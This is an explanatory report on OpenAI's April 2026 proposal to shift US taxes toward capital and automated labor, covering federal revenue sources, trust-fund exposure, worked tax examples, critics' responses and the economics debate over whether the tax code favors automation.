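# OpenAI's April 2026 proposal to tax automated labor and shift taxes toward capital

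## How the United States taxes wages, profits and investment gains

On 6 April 2026, OpenAI released a 13-page policy paper, *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*. The company warned that AI could shift income from wages to profits and investment gains, weakening the taxes that pay for social programs. It suggested that policymakers rely more on taxes on capital and explore taxes related to automated labor (Fortune, 2026).

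In fiscal year 2026, which ended on 30 September, the US government took in $5.40 trillion and spent $7.40 trillion, according to *US annual budget gap hits nearly $2 trillion, largest in 5 years* (Burns, 2026). Most of the revenue came from four taxes. Many other rich countries also rely on a value-added tax, a sales tax that businesses pay at each stage of production. The United States has no federal value-added tax, so it has fewer other ways to make up for a fall in revenue from wages.

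### The four taxes

The individual income tax applies to nearly everything a person receives in a year, including wages, interest, rent, pension payments and profits from a business they own. Most people first subtract a standard deduction ($16,100 for a single person in 2026), then pay rising rates on successive slices of what remains, their taxable income. The IRS (2025) lists seven rates for 2026, from 10 percent on the first $12,400 of a single person's taxable income to 37 percent on anything above $640,600. A single worker with a salary of $100,000 has $83,900 of taxable income. She pays 10 percent on the first $12,400, 12 percent on the next $38,000 and 22 percent on the last $33,500, for a total of $13,170.

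The payroll tax falls only on earnings from work. Employer and worker each pay 6.2 percent for Social Security, the public pension and disability program, and 1.45 percent for Medicare's hospital insurance, which mainly covers people over 65. The worker on $100,000 pays $7,650, and her employer pays the same. The Social Security tax applies only to earnings up to a cap, which is $184,500 for 2026, according to the Social Security Administration's *Automatic Determinations* page. The Medicare tax has no cap, and workers pay a further 0.9 percent on earnings above $200,000 ($250,000 for married couples). Because of the cap, someone who earns $400,000 pays the same $11,439 into Social Security as someone who earns $184,500. If software replaced either of them, Social Security would lose the same amount, though the government would lose much more income tax from the higher-paid job.

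Corporations pay a flat 21 percent tax on their profits, which are their sales minus wages, materials, interest and the cost of equipment. Partnerships and most small firms do not pay this tax. Their owners report the profits on their individual returns instead.

A capital gain is the profit from selling an asset, such as shares or a building, for more than it cost. The owner owes no tax on the gain until the sale. The capital gains tax is part of the individual income tax but has its own, lower rates of 0, 15 or 20 percent, depending on income, for assets the owner has held for more than a year. The same rates apply to most dividends. People with high incomes also pay a 3.8 percent surtax on investment income, so the top rate is 23.8 percent.

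Congress's Joint Economic Committee publishes tax receipts by source. It doesn't list capital gains taxes separately because people pay them on the same return as the tax on their wages.

| Tax | What it falls on | Main 2026 rates | Receipts, fiscal 2026 | Share of revenue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Individual income tax | Wages, pensions, interest, business profits of owners | 10 to 37% | $2,846 billion, including capital gains | 52.7% |
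| Capital gains tax | Profit on the sale of assets | 0, 15 or 20%, plus 3.8% at high incomes | Within the line above | Within the line above |
| Payroll tax | Earnings from work | 15.3% up to $184,500, then 2.9%, split between employer and worker; 0.9% more from high earners | $1,812 billion | 33.5% |
| Corporate income tax | Profits of corporations | 21% | $381 billion | 7.1% |

Tariffs brought in another 3.2 percent. They would have brought in more, but the Supreme Court struck down a large part of them and the Treasury refunded $145 billion. Excise taxes, estate taxes and smaller items make up the rest.

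The corporate share has shrunk quickly, with receipts falling from $530 billion in fiscal 2024 to $452 billion in 2025. The Congressional Budget Office's *Monthly Budget Review* (2025) attributes the drop partly to a July 2025 law that let corporations take larger deductions for certain investments. Postponed deadlines also exaggerated the drop by moving about $35 billion of older payments into 2024. Corporate tax was 1.5 percent of GDP in 2025, compared with a 50-year average of 1.8 percent, while the individual income tax was 8.8 percent, compared with an average of 8.0. Official forecasts do not show a shift back toward taxing company profits. The White House (2026) projected in its budget tables that corporate receipts would grow by 64 percent between 2026 and 2036, payroll receipts by 68 percent and individual income tax receipts by 93 percent.

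### Which programs depend on which tax

Social Security has its own tax and trust funds. According to White House tables, its share of the payroll tax raised about $1,284 billion in fiscal 2025. That covered roughly 82% of the $1,569 billion it paid in benefits. The rest came from income tax that some retirees pay on their benefits, interest on the trust funds' bonds, and drawing down the funds. By law, the program can pay out only what the funds hold, so a lasting fall in taxable wages would eventually reduce benefits unless Congress acted.

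Medicare's hospital insurance also has a trust fund, which is funded mainly by the 2.9 percent payroll tax. Medicare's coverage of doctors' visits and prescription drugs is funded by premiums and by general revenue, which includes individual and corporate income taxes.

No dedicated federal tax funds Medicaid, the joint federal-state health insurance program for people with low incomes, SNAP, which helps poor households buy food, or federal housing assistance. Congress pays for these programs out of general revenue and borrowing. Borrowing covered about 27 cents of every dollar the government spent in fiscal 2026. If income tax receipts fell, Medicaid payments would continue the next month, but the deficit would grow. Pressure for cuts would then come through Congress rather than from a depleted trust fund.

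Axios' *OpenAI proposes new AI doom scenario* (2026) quotes a passage in which OpenAI named Social Security and Medicaid as programs at risk. A shift of income from wages to dividends affects the two programs differently. People who receive dividends usually owe some income tax on them, which helps pay for Medicaid, but they owe no Social Security payroll tax on them.

### How much federal revenue comes from labor

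Writers in this debate use two figures for the share of federal revenue that comes from labor, 84 percent and "about three quarters". The 84 percent figure appears in *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor* (Price and Suresh, 2026), a study from the research organization RAND. Price and Suresh add up individual income taxes and payroll taxes, which made up 84 percent of federal revenue in 2024, and describe both as taxes on labor income. The sum is correct, and the same calculation gives 86 percent for fiscal 2026, but the description is too broad because the individual income tax also falls on dividends, capital gains and the profits of business owners.

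In *The future of tax policy*, the economists Korinek and Lockwood (2026) exclude the part of the individual income tax that falls on business and investment income. In the 2023 data they use, payroll taxes brought in about 36 percent of revenue and individual income taxes about 49 percent. Roughly a fifth of the income tax, or about 10 percent of revenue, came from business and investment income. Without that part, the two taxes brought in about 75 percent of revenue.

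Three quarters is the better estimate of labor's share of federal revenue, but it is approximate because some income comes from both labor and capital. Korinek and Lockwood count retirement income as labor income, though a withdrawal from a retirement account is partly old wages and partly the growth of the shares in the account. Similarly, the "business income" of a dentist who owns her practice is largely pay for her own work. Labor's share of fiscal 2026 revenue is about 76 percent if business and investment still supply a fifth of the income tax, but that fifth may have grown. The Congressional Budget Office's *Monthly Budget Review for January 2026* (2026) reports that taxes withheld from paychecks were up 4 percent in the first four months of the fiscal year, while other payments of income and payroll tax, net of refunds, were up 42 percent. Investors and business owners make many of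 those other payments, though postponed deadlines probably account for some of the jump.

### Terms for the argument over labor and capital

A tax base is what a tax falls on, such as earnings for the payroll tax and profits for the corporate tax. How far automation would shrink the payroll tax base and enlarge the corporate tax base depends on the labor share, the part of national income that goes to workers as wages and benefits. If an economy produces $100 of income and workers get $60, the gross labor share is 60 percent. If $15 of the $100 only replaces machines and buildings as they wear out, net income is $85 and the net labor share is 60/85, or about 71 percent. Nearly all the rest is capital income, which people get from owning things.

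An average tax rate is total tax divided by total income. The worker earning $100,000 costs her employer $107,650, including the employer's half of the payroll tax. Income tax and both halves of the payroll tax total $28,470, an average rate of 26.4 percent. The effective marginal tax rate is the share of income from one more hour of work or one more investment that goes to taxes. A $1,000 raise costs her employer $1,076.50, of which $373 goes to taxes, so her marginal rate is 34.6 percent.

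For investments, the marginal rate depends heavily on when a company may deduct what it spends. Suppose a server costs $1,000 and wears out after a year, and investors will fund it only if they expect to earn at least 8 percent. This minimum is called the normal return. The server brings in $1,080. If the company deducts the $1,000 at the end of the year, it has a profit of $80, pays $16.80 in corporate tax and keeps $63.20. The tax reduces the return from 8 percent to 6.3 percent, an effective marginal rate of 21 percent, so investors will put their money elsewhere.

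If the company can instead deduct the full cost of the server on the day it buys it, the deduction cuts the tax on its other profits by $210, so the server's net cost is $790. This is called expensing, and US law allows it for equipment under the name "100% bonus depreciation". At the end of the year the company has no cost left to deduct, so it pays 21 percent of the whole $1,080, which is $226.80. It keeps $853.20, exactly 8 percent more than $790. Because the tax has not reduced its 8 percent return, the company's effective marginal rate is zero, even though it paid the full statutory rate.

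Expensing still leaves profits above the normal return taxed. Suppose the server brings in $1,500. The extra $420 is economic rent, a return above what the investor needed, which might come from a patent or a lack of competitors. The company now pays $315 in tax. Of that, $226.80 repays the government's $210 with 8 percent interest, and the remaining $88.20 is 21 percent of the $420. The tax therefore falls only on the rent, and the company would still have bought the server.

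In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood state the general result that a tax on cash flow, with full expensing and no deduction for interest, can in theory fall only on rents. The US corporate tax differs from that model because companies may also deduct interest, within limits. A company that borrows to buy its server and deducts both the price and the interest can face an effective marginal rate below zero, which amounts to a subsidy. Korinek and Lockwood also note two practical difficulties. First, the result holds only if the government gives as much relief for losses as it collects on equal gains, but a start-up with no profits has no tax bill to reduce by $210 this year. Second, rent is hard to tell from luck. If an investor puts $100 into each of ten ventures, nine fail and the tenth pays $1,080, the winner looks like an enormous rent, but the investor has earned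 only 8 percent on the whole $1,000.

A profitable company can pay a substantial average tax rate while paying no tax on its next investment. This is one reason economists disagree over whether the United States taxes capital too little.

Economists use the term tax incidence for who ends up poorer because of a tax, and neither rate determines it. The employer pays $7,650 in payroll tax for the worker earning $100,000, but if it would otherwise have paid her $107,650, she bears that whole tax. Shareholders may likewise pass part of the corporate tax on to workers through lower wages or to customers through higher prices. The same would be true of a tax on automation. If a $100 tax on a warehouse robot led its owner to raise prices by $60 in total and accept $40 less profit, customers would bear 60 percent of the tax.

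## What OpenAI's paper says about taxes

Tax reform is one of 20 ideas in OpenAI's paper, which also covers safety audits, electricity grids and a shorter working week. *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy*, an OpenAI newsletter from the day of the release, lists the tax idea as "Modernize the tax base". On the web page that introduces the paper, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), OpenAI calls its ideas "intentionally early and exploratory" and invites others to refine or challenge them.

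### The tax passage

OpenAI starts from the prediction that economic activity "may shift" toward corporate profits and capital gains, "potentially" leaving the government less reliant on wages and payroll taxes. InvestmentNews' *OpenAI calls for taxing AI use to shore up fraying safety nets* (2026) quotes this prediction and the warning that the shift "could erode the tax base" that funds Social Security, Medicaid, SNAP and housing assistance. Besides taxes on capital and automated labor, the remedies CFO Dive quotes include incentives for employers to keep and retrain workers.

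| Part of the passage | OpenAI's wording | What OpenAI left open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capital gains | "higher taxes on capital gains at the top" | The rate, and the income at which "the top" begins |
| Company profits | "corporate income" | The rate, and whether deductions such as expensing would stay |
| AI profits | "targeted measures on sustained AI-driven returns" | Which companies would pay, and how to separate AI returns from other profit |
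| Automated labor | "exploring new approaches such as taxes related to automated labor" | What counts as automated labor, who would pay and how the government would collect the money |
| Employers | "wage-linked incentives" | Their size, their cost and which workers they would cover |

In a passage about protecting revenue, OpenAI wrote that tax policy "should adapt", in a sentence that Axios quotes, and that the incentives for employers "should" accompany the tax increases. Those incentives, which are a tax break, are the most definite measure in the passage. OpenAI wrote only that policymakers "could" increase taxes, and it presented a tax on automated labor as something to explore.

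OpenAI's paper does not define automated labor, and this omission matters as much as the missing rates. The paper does not choose between taxing the replacement of workers and taxing the software that does their work. Suppose an insurer replaces ten claims clerks with software, while a new competitor opens with the same software and no clerks. Both companies use automated labor in the ordinary sense. A tax on replacement would favor the competitor, which replaced no one, while a tax on the software would treat the two alike.

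The paper also didn't estimate revenue. OpenAI wrote that the tax changes together "would help stabilize funding for essential programs", but nobody can check that without proposed tax rates, and the incentives for employers would lower revenue. Another of the 20 ideas would raise spending by automatically expanding benefits such as cash payments and wage insurance once measures of AI-related job loss crossed a set threshold.

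### Which of the named programs are at risk

Social Security is the best example of what OpenAI warns about, because its main tax falls only on earnings. InvestmentNews reports that the Congressional Budget Office expects the trust fund for retirees and survivors to run out of money by 2032. That forecast mostly reflects an aging population, so AI would worsen a shortfall that is already expected.

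The warning fits Medicaid, SNAP and housing assistance less well, because they draw on general revenue, which taxes on growing profits and capital gains would add to. Whether these programs would lose funding depends on how much of the extra profit the government managed to tax. Job losses would also raise spending on Medicaid and SNAP, because more people would qualify for them.

OpenAI's list omits Medicare, although Medicare's payroll-funded hospital insurance is more exposed to a fall in wages than three of the four programs named. OpenAI introduced the list as examples ("core programs like"), but the examples blur the difference between a program that loses revenue from its own dedicated tax and one that competes for a share of the general budget.

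### Errors in the coverage

Several outlets dropped OpenAI's hedges. City AM's *OpenAI calls for ‘tax on automated labour’* presents an idea to explore as a demand, and PQ Magazine's *Time to modernise the tax base* changes "may shift" to "will shift". PYMNTS's *OpenAI Calls for AI Taxes to Protect Safety Nets* also presents the tax on automated labor as a firm request, though it correctly notes that OpenAI gave no rates. OpenAI is partly to blame, because its own newsletter summarized the idea as "Shift tax systems toward capital and AI-driven gains", without a "could".

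Other reports merged the paper's separate suggestions. The Decoder described corporate taxes on "sustained AI-driven returns", and City AM placed the automated-labor tax under the same heading. A higher corporate tax rate would apply to a railroad or a supermarket chain, while a measure aimed at AI returns might affect only a few dozen companies.

Bill Gates's 2017 proposal to tax a robot as much as the worker it replaced has also become associated with the paper. InvestmentNews mentions it next to OpenAI's proposal and credits it to Gates, but the label "robot tax" could lead readers to assume that the two are the same. Gates's proposal is more specific than OpenAI's. Under his rule, software that replaced the worker on $100,000 in the earlier example would owe up to $28,470 a year.

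The second is an exemption from federal income tax for people who earn under $100,000. Vinod Khosla, a venture capitalist and early investor in OpenAI, proposed it and would pay for it with higher taxes on capital gains. Fortune (2026) covered his plan and OpenAI's in one article, which makes them easy to confuse.

### How the incentive for employers might work

OpenAI wanted the incentives to encourage companies to "retain, retrain, and invest in workers" and to resemble "existing R&D-style credits". A $100 tax credit reduces a company's tax bill by $100. The federal research credit rewards spending above a baseline. In the version many companies use, the credit is 14 percent of research spending beyond half the company's average for the previous three years.

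The same formula can apply to wages. Suppose a company has paid 100 workers $80,000 each for the past three years, or $8 million a year. Its baseline is $4 million. If it keeps everyone, it gets a credit of 14 percent of the $4 million above the baseline, which is $560,000. If it dismisses 20 people, its payroll falls to $6.4 million and its credit to $336,000. Each job it keeps adds $11,200 to this year's credit.

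The credit could change a company's decision when a worker and the software that would replace her cost about the same. Each worker costs $86,120, including the employer's payroll tax. If software could do one worker's job for $78,000, the company would save $8,120 by switching. The credit lowers the worker's cost to $74,920, which gives the company a reason to keep her. If the software costs $30,000, it is still cheaper than the worker, so the credit doesn't change the decision.

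Even the close decision changes when the moving baseline is taken into account. Wages the company pays this year raise its baseline in each of the next three years, which reduces its later credits for this worker by $5,600. Her true cost is then about $80,520, which makes the software cheaper.

The credit's main weakness is that the government pays for jobs that companies would have kept anyway. Suppose the company would have dismissed five people without the credit and dismisses nobody with it. The government has then spent $560,000 to save five jobs, or $112,000 each, which is more than the workers earn. Social Security's receipts imply that it taxed about $10.4 trillion of earnings in fiscal 2025. If all of that qualified under this formula, the credit would cost about $725 billion a year, nearly twice what the corporate tax raised in fiscal 2026.

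Congress could cut the waste with a higher baseline, say 90 percent of the company's payroll in a fixed past year. The company in the example would get a credit on only $800,000 of wages. The cost would drop to $112,000, or $22,400 for each of the five jobs, and this year's wages would no longer reduce later credits. But a company that had to cut more than ten of its 100 workers would fall below the baseline and get nothing for keeping the others, so the credit would fail where automation was moving fastest. A fixed baseline also goes out of date, so growing companies would collect money for hiring they had already planned.

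Retraining is easier to reward because a company can document what it spends. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler have proposed a credit for 30 percent of a company's spending on AI training, up to $2,500 per employee each year, according to Osmonbekov (2026), in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*. A company that spent $5,000 on one employee's training would get $1,500 back, even if it had already planned to spend the money without the credit.

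### Earlier tax ideas from Altman and OpenAI

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has argued for taxing capital rather than labor since at least 2021. His essay from that year, *Moore's Law for Everything*, proposed that large companies give 2.5 percent of their market value each year, in shares, to a fund for all adult citizens. Gardels recalls this part of the plan in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*. Landowners would also pay 2.5 percent of the value of their land each year, in dollars. Altman estimated that after a decade the fund could pay each American adult about $13,500 a year.

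Those taxes would have been much harder on a company like OpenAI than most of what it suggested in 2026. A company owes a tax on its market value even if it has never made a profit, whereas it owes no corporate income tax while it makes losses, and its owners owe no capital gains tax until they sell. Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in the funding round it completed shortly before the paper came out, CFO Dive reports, so Altman's tax would have taken $21.3 billion in shares in one year. After ten years, the original owners of any company in the scheme would have given up about 22 percent of it. The 2026 tax passage also doesn't propose a land tax, although land is unusually easy to tax because owners can't move it abroad.

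Between the essay and the paper, OpenAI asked Washington for policies that would favor capital rather than tax it more. InvestmentNews describes the company's January 2025 economic blueprint (OpenAI, 2025) as concentrating on infrastructure investment and light regulation. OpenAI also asked the government to extend a tax credit for chip manufacturing to AI data centers, servers and parts of the electricity grid, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Urges US to Widen Chips Act Tax Credit*.

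A government could grant that request and still raise taxes on capital. The credit would make new data centers cheaper to build, while a higher corporate tax rate would take more of the profit from successful ones. But companies building quickly would recover part of the increase through the credit, unlike companies in other industries.

### Was the paper cover for avoiding regulation?

Anton Leicht, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, argued on the day of the release that changes this large need a lot of political work and will not simply emerge as an alternative to regulation. On that reading, he wrote, the paper was "comms work to provide cover for regulatory nihilism". Goldman (2026), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big*, reports his argument and his suggestion that the AI industry put its lobbying and political money behind the agenda. Salvaggio (2026) dismissed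 the paper as a "policymercial", an advertisement in the form of policy.

Critics could point out that in 2024 OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers of advanced AI submit safety plans and face liability for catastrophic harm. Tech Policy Press contrasted that opposition with the paper's calls for audits and incident reports. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was also the largest donor to Leading the Future, a political action committee that campaigned against Alex Bores, the main sponsor of New York's AI safety law. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI told Goldman that he hoped OpenAI would stop "attacking politicians pushing the very policies OpenAI is now endorsing".

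Calvin also called the paper "a real improvement" on OpenAI's earlier documents, and other skeptics defended parts of it. Lucia Velasco, an economist at the Inter-American Development Bank, described OpenAI as "the most interested party" in the debate but agreed that governments had fallen behind. The Searchlight Institute's *Will OpenAI keep its promise to 'Keep People First?'* finds a solid base of redistributive ideas in the paper despite the company's financial interest. Nicastro's libertarian response, *Sam Altman's (Not So) New Deal for Superintelligent AI* (2026), praises the deregulatory parts and attacks the redistribution.

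The paper is some evidence against Leicht's reading. In it, OpenAI called for "common-sense AI regulation", including audits of the most capable models. In September 2026 the company went further and asked Congress for mandatory national rules, with independent assessments and evaluations before release (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). A company that wanted no regulation would have little reason to do this.

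Five days after that report, Stan (2026), in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, described a super PAC with money from OpenAI's president that was trying to get federal law to override state AI laws. The two efforts are compatible if Congress passes strong national rules, but AI companies would face less regulation than before if Congress overrode state laws without replacing them.

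Altman's 2021 essay is evidence against the charge that the tax proposals are purely public relations, because in it he proposed a stiffer tax on companies like his own, years before the fights over these state laws. A criticism from Soribel Feliz, a former Senate adviser on AI, is harder to answer. She told Goldman that the ideas were "not wrong" but that OpenAI had left a gap between naming solutions and building ways to carry them out. The tax passage supports her criticism, since it gives no rates or definitions.

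### What OpenAI has done since April

OpenAI offered research grants and opened a space in Washington for policy discussions. By 9 June it had received more than 400 responses and stopped accepting new ones. On 17 August it announced grants to 14 projects, according to OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026). The projects share $1 million and up to another $1 million in credits for OpenAI's models.

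One grant went to the Tax Foundation, a center-right research group in Washington. It will study how AI could change the shares of tax revenue that come from wages, profits and capital gains, and judge possible taxes by criteria such as simplicity and economic efficiency. The Windfall Trust, another recipient, will run working groups on tax and welfare policy in several countries. Projects last six months, and OpenAI expects results in 2027.

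Salvaggio objected that OpenAI was paying for research to advance its own proposals. But applicants had more freedom than that, since OpenAI asked them to name a proposal they would "develop, evaluate, or challenge". The Tax Foundation was also an unlikely choice for a company that wanted only praise. Its analyst Alex Muresianu said in June that the worst predictions about jobs "haven't really materialized" and that Congress should stick to tax reforms that make sense with or without AI, according to Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026). A commentary in Fortune (2026) that month warned against "bad fiscal policy" and argued that past economic upheavals had, if anything, led to broader tax bases.

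Altman told a conference in late May that the "jobs apocalypse" he had feared looked less likely, Roll Call reports. If he is right, wages will shrink more slowly as a share of income, and the tax base that OpenAI wanted to protect will shrink more slowly too.

Altman has since talked more in public about ownership than about taxes. In June he met Senator Bernie Sanders, who wants the public to own half of the leading AI companies. Altman told Sanders that he favored a public stake but could not support 50 percent (Cappelletti and Kim, 2026, *Donald Trump, Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman are all talking*). Under the tax Altman proposed in 2021, the public's stake would also have reached 50 percent after about 27 years.

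Members of Congress have proposed AI taxes with the kind of detail that OpenAI left out. One House bill would tax AI companies on their revenue or on the tokens (units of text or data) that their models process, at rates that rise with unemployment. Osmonbekov asked OpenAI in September whether it supported the proposed AI taxes, but neither OpenAI nor its rival Anthropic responded. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested a 3 percent tax on revenue from the use of AI models.

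## Whether workers are taxed more heavily than machines

OpenAI's suggestion to rely more on taxes on capital assumes that capital is lightly taxed today. The best-known evidence for this is *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, 2020), which estimated that taxes take about 25.5 percent of what an employer spends on a worker, but only about 5 percent of the return on equipment and software. *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas* (2026), by Michel, who directs tax policy studies at the libertarian Cato Institute, disagrees and puts the average rate on labor at 17 percent and the top rate on corporate shares at roughly 40 percent. The estimates differ so much mainly because they measure different things.

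### Where the 25.5 and 5 percent come from

Acemoglu and colleagues calculate the tax on labor as the share of an employer's spending on a worker that never reaches the worker. Payroll tax takes 15.3 percent of salary, and income tax takes about 10 percent, the average for everyone below the top 5 percent of earners. Health insurance and pension contributions are untaxed, but workers value them at only about 65 cents on the dollar, so the economists count the other 35 cents as a tax. The total is close to the 26.4 percent average rate for the worker earning $100,000 in the earlier example. Counting the public benefits people lose when they take a job raises the rate to 33.5 percent.

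For capital, the economists compared what an investment must earn before tax with what savers keep. If software has to earn 4.21 percent a year for savers to end up with 4 percent, taxes take 5 percent of the return. The gap depends on the corporate tax rate, how soon the company deducts the purchase price, how much it borrows and how much tax its investors owe. For the corporate rate, the economists used the 17.5 percent of profits that corporations actually paid in 2018 rather than the statutory 21 percent. They also took into account that US households directly held only 37 percent of corporate stock that year, and treated the rest as belonging to funds and accounts that owe no further tax.

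By this method, the tax rate on equipment and software fell from about 20 percent in 2000 to 10 percent in the 2010s, then to 5 percent after the 2017 tax law. Larger early deductions explain about half of the decline before 2017.

The MIT Stone Center's *How the US tax code incentivizes companies to replace workers with AI* (2026) repeated these estimates in October. It adds that Congress made 100 percent bonus depreciation permanent in 2025, after letting it shrink for a few years. It also applies the argument to AI, warning that demand for automation steers developers away from tools that would help workers. The center gives 5 percent as the rate "today", but Acemoglu and colleagues calculated it for the 2018 tax system.

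Even so, the Congressional Research Service's *Marginal Effective Tax Rates* (2025) supports the figure, putting the marginal rate under the 2025 law at 3.3 percent for corporate equipment and 1.8 percent for software. Software that a corporation pays for with shareholders' money faces a rate of 7.8 percent, while software it buys entirely on credit faces a rate of minus 23.3 percent. The rate on credit is negative because the corporation deducts the interest, while many lenders owe little or no tax on it. Commercial buildings, which don't qualify for expensing, face a rate of 22.1 percent.

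The 25.5 and 5 percent rates aren't directly comparable, because the first is a share of a worker's whole cost and the second is a share of only the return on software. In the data that Acemoglu and colleagues use, software loses about 23 percent of its value each year, and savers want a return of about 4 percent in addition. So $100 of software costs about $27.60 a year, including 21 cents of tax. Raising the tax on its return to 25.5 percent would increase the yearly cost by roughly 4 percent, to about $28.80. That could change an employer's decision when software and a worker cost nearly the same, but it wouldn't save the job of someone whose work software can do at half the price.

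### What the model implies for an automation tax

Acemoglu and colleagues treat production as a range of tasks, ordered by how well people do them compared with machines. Companies automate until a person and a machine would cost the same for the next task, so automating the last few tasks saves them very little, but society can still lose a good deal. Suppose a worker costs $100 for a task and a machine costs $95. The company saves $5 by automating, but $25.50 of the worker's cost was tax. The economists also assume that 15 percent of her remaining pay is more than she needed to take the job, based on how much people's earnings fall when they lose a job. The real cost of her time is therefore about $63, and the company has replaced it with $95 of machinery. The loss is smaller if she soon finds similar work.

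If other taxes stay unchanged, the best automation tax in the model is 10.15 percent. A company would then automate a task only if doing so cut the task's cost by more than 10.15 percent. The $95 machine would no longer be worth buying, but an $80 machine would. Employment would rise by 1.14 percent and the labor share by 1.93 percentage points, while net output would fall by 0.1 percent. The overall benefit to households would be tiny, equivalent to a 0.09 percent rise in consumption.

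The economists calculated this automation tax for the 2010s, when capital was taxed at 10 percent. The MIT Stone Center applies it to the "current tax system" without mentioning that it was calculated for the 2010s. With capital taxed at 5 percent, the model would probably produce a higher automation tax.

*Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* also ranks an automation tax below cutting the tax on labor to 18.2 percent and raising the tax on capital to 26.7 percent. In its model, those two changes raise employment by 4 percent and leave no need for an automation tax. It estimates that the capital tax cuts between 2000 and the mid-2010s cost the government about $163,000 per additional job, while a payroll tax cut with the same total cost would have cost about $46,000 per job. Zwick (2020), in *Discussion of “Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?”*, argues that the first number is probably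 too high, because companies that deduct more now pay more tax later.

The 26.7 percent figure depends heavily on how much capital people would withdraw if taxes on it rose. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that the supply of capital grows by 0.65 percent when savers keep 1 percent more of their return. Zwick, an economist at the University of Chicago, cited an estimate of 6 to 14 percent, but it comes from a temporary tax break, and companies rush to buy before such a break expires. Another discussant, Lawrence Katz, worried that capital could move abroad. Robert Hall said that if supply were infinitely responsive, the best tax on capital would be around 10 percent. Acemoglu replied that the best studies of savers point to about 0.7 percent. The current rate of 5 percent is below even Hall's figure, so the claim that capital is taxed at too low a rate is safer than any particular target.

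The discussants questioned whether the automation tax would work in practice. It is supposed to fall only on machines doing tasks that people still do almost as cheaply, and Katz doubted that tax officials could identify them. A self-driving truck might at first do little more than replace a driver, but cheaper transport could later open new markets and create other jobs. Zwick expected companies to relabel their equipment to avoid the tax, as consultants already help them reclassify parts of buildings to qualify for bonus depreciation. Acemoglu agreed that the practical side needed more thought. If the tax proved unworkable, he said, the government could still reduce subsidies to capital and cut payroll taxes. A later section covers other economists' models of an automation tax, which rest on different reasons for having one.

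Olivier Blanchard, another economist at the conference, was disappointed that the paper had so little direct evidence that taxes affect automation. Companies do invest more when they can deduct the cost of equipment faster. Zwick and Mahon (2017), in *Tax Policy and Heterogeneous Investment Behavior*, studied more than 120,000 firms and found that bonus depreciation raised investment in eligible equipment by 10.4 percent between 2001 and 2004 and by 16.9 percent between 2008 and 2010, relative to ineligible equipment. But in the studies Zwick reviewed, total employment stayed flat or rose. One found that companies hired more skilled workers and employed fewer unskilled ones.

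Those results are consistent with the model, in which cutting taxes on capital also creates some jobs, but fewer than cutting taxes on labor. But they make it hard to argue that expensing has reduced total employment so far. Watson's *Increasing the Tax Burden on Capital Investment and Automation Hurts Workers* cites similar evidence on robots. A study of 17 countries from 1993 to 2007 found that robots raised wages and productivity without reducing total hours worked, though they did some harm to low-skilled workers.

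### Is expensing a subsidy?

Watson, who works at the Tax Foundation, and Michel reply that companies already deduct wages in the year they pay them. Expensing treats machines the same way, so they do not consider it a subsidy.

An example shows where this is right. Suppose a company needs a job done for three years. It could hire a worker for $100,000 a year before payroll tax, paid at the end of each year, or buy software for $257,710 upfront. If the company's investors want an 8 percent annual return, the two options cost the same before tax.

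The example now adds the 21 percent corporate tax and the employer's 7.65 percent payroll tax. If the employer bears the payroll tax, the worker costs $107,650 a year. If the worker bears it, her salary falls to $92,894 and her total cost stays at $100,000. The table gives the software's cost as the yearly wage bill that would leave the company equally well off after corporate tax.

| How the company deducts the software | Yearly cost of software | If the employer bears the payroll tax | If the worker bears it |
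| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full price at once (expensing) | $100,000 | Software is cheaper by $7,650 | Equal |
| One third each year | $103,750 | Software is cheaper by $3,900 | Worker is cheaper by $3,750 |
| Full price at once, plus interest on a loan for the whole price | $97,000 | Software is cheaper by $10,650 | Software is cheaper by $3,000 |

With expensing and no debt, the corporate tax reduces the cost of both options by 21 percent and doesn't affect the choice between them. Michel and Watson are right about this case. If the company had to spread the deduction for software over three years, the tax would slightly favor the worker. If the company borrows, the tax favors software even when the worker bears the whole payroll tax.

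This also explains an old dispute between the Tax Foundation and the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a left-leaning research group, over whether bonus depreciation produces negative tax rates. The answer depends on whether the company borrows. Ending the subsidy in the table would therefore require limiting the interest deduction, expensing, or both.

Raising the corporate tax rate would not change the result in the first row. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) similarly proves, in a formal model, that a tax taking the same share of all profit does not change the most profitable level of automation. The rate matters once the company has to spread its deduction over time. At a 35 percent corporate rate, the software in the second row would cost the equivalent of about $107,600 a year, almost as much as a worker whose employer bears the payroll tax. The rules on expensing therefore determine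 whether the higher corporate income taxes OpenAI suggested would discourage automation or only raise money.

Whether expensing counts as a subsidy also depends on the kind of tax it is compared with. An income tax normally lets companies deduct costs as they use things up. A year's wages buy a year's work, so deducting them at once fits that rule, but deducting three years of software at once does not. Michel prefers the cash-flow approach, which expenses every purchase, because savers have often already paid tax on the wages they invest, and taxing the normal return would tax those wages again. Acemoglu and colleagues would tax the normal return because, in their model, doing so lets the government tax work less. Better estimates of current rates won't settle this disagreement, because it is about what to tax.

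Michel also says that Acemoglu and colleagues got such a low rate mainly because they failed to account properly for timing. Michel (2026) repeats the charge in *The AI Tax Movement Is Built on a Myth*, calling such statistics mostly "accounting timing". The charge is partly right, because Acemoglu and colleagues calculated the corporate rate from tax receipts, which dip when companies take large early deductions and recover later. But the Congressional Research Service uses the statutory rate, counts future taxes at their present value and still gets rates below 4 percent. Watson himself writes that expensing reduces the marginal rate on a break-even investment to zero, and he considers that a good result.

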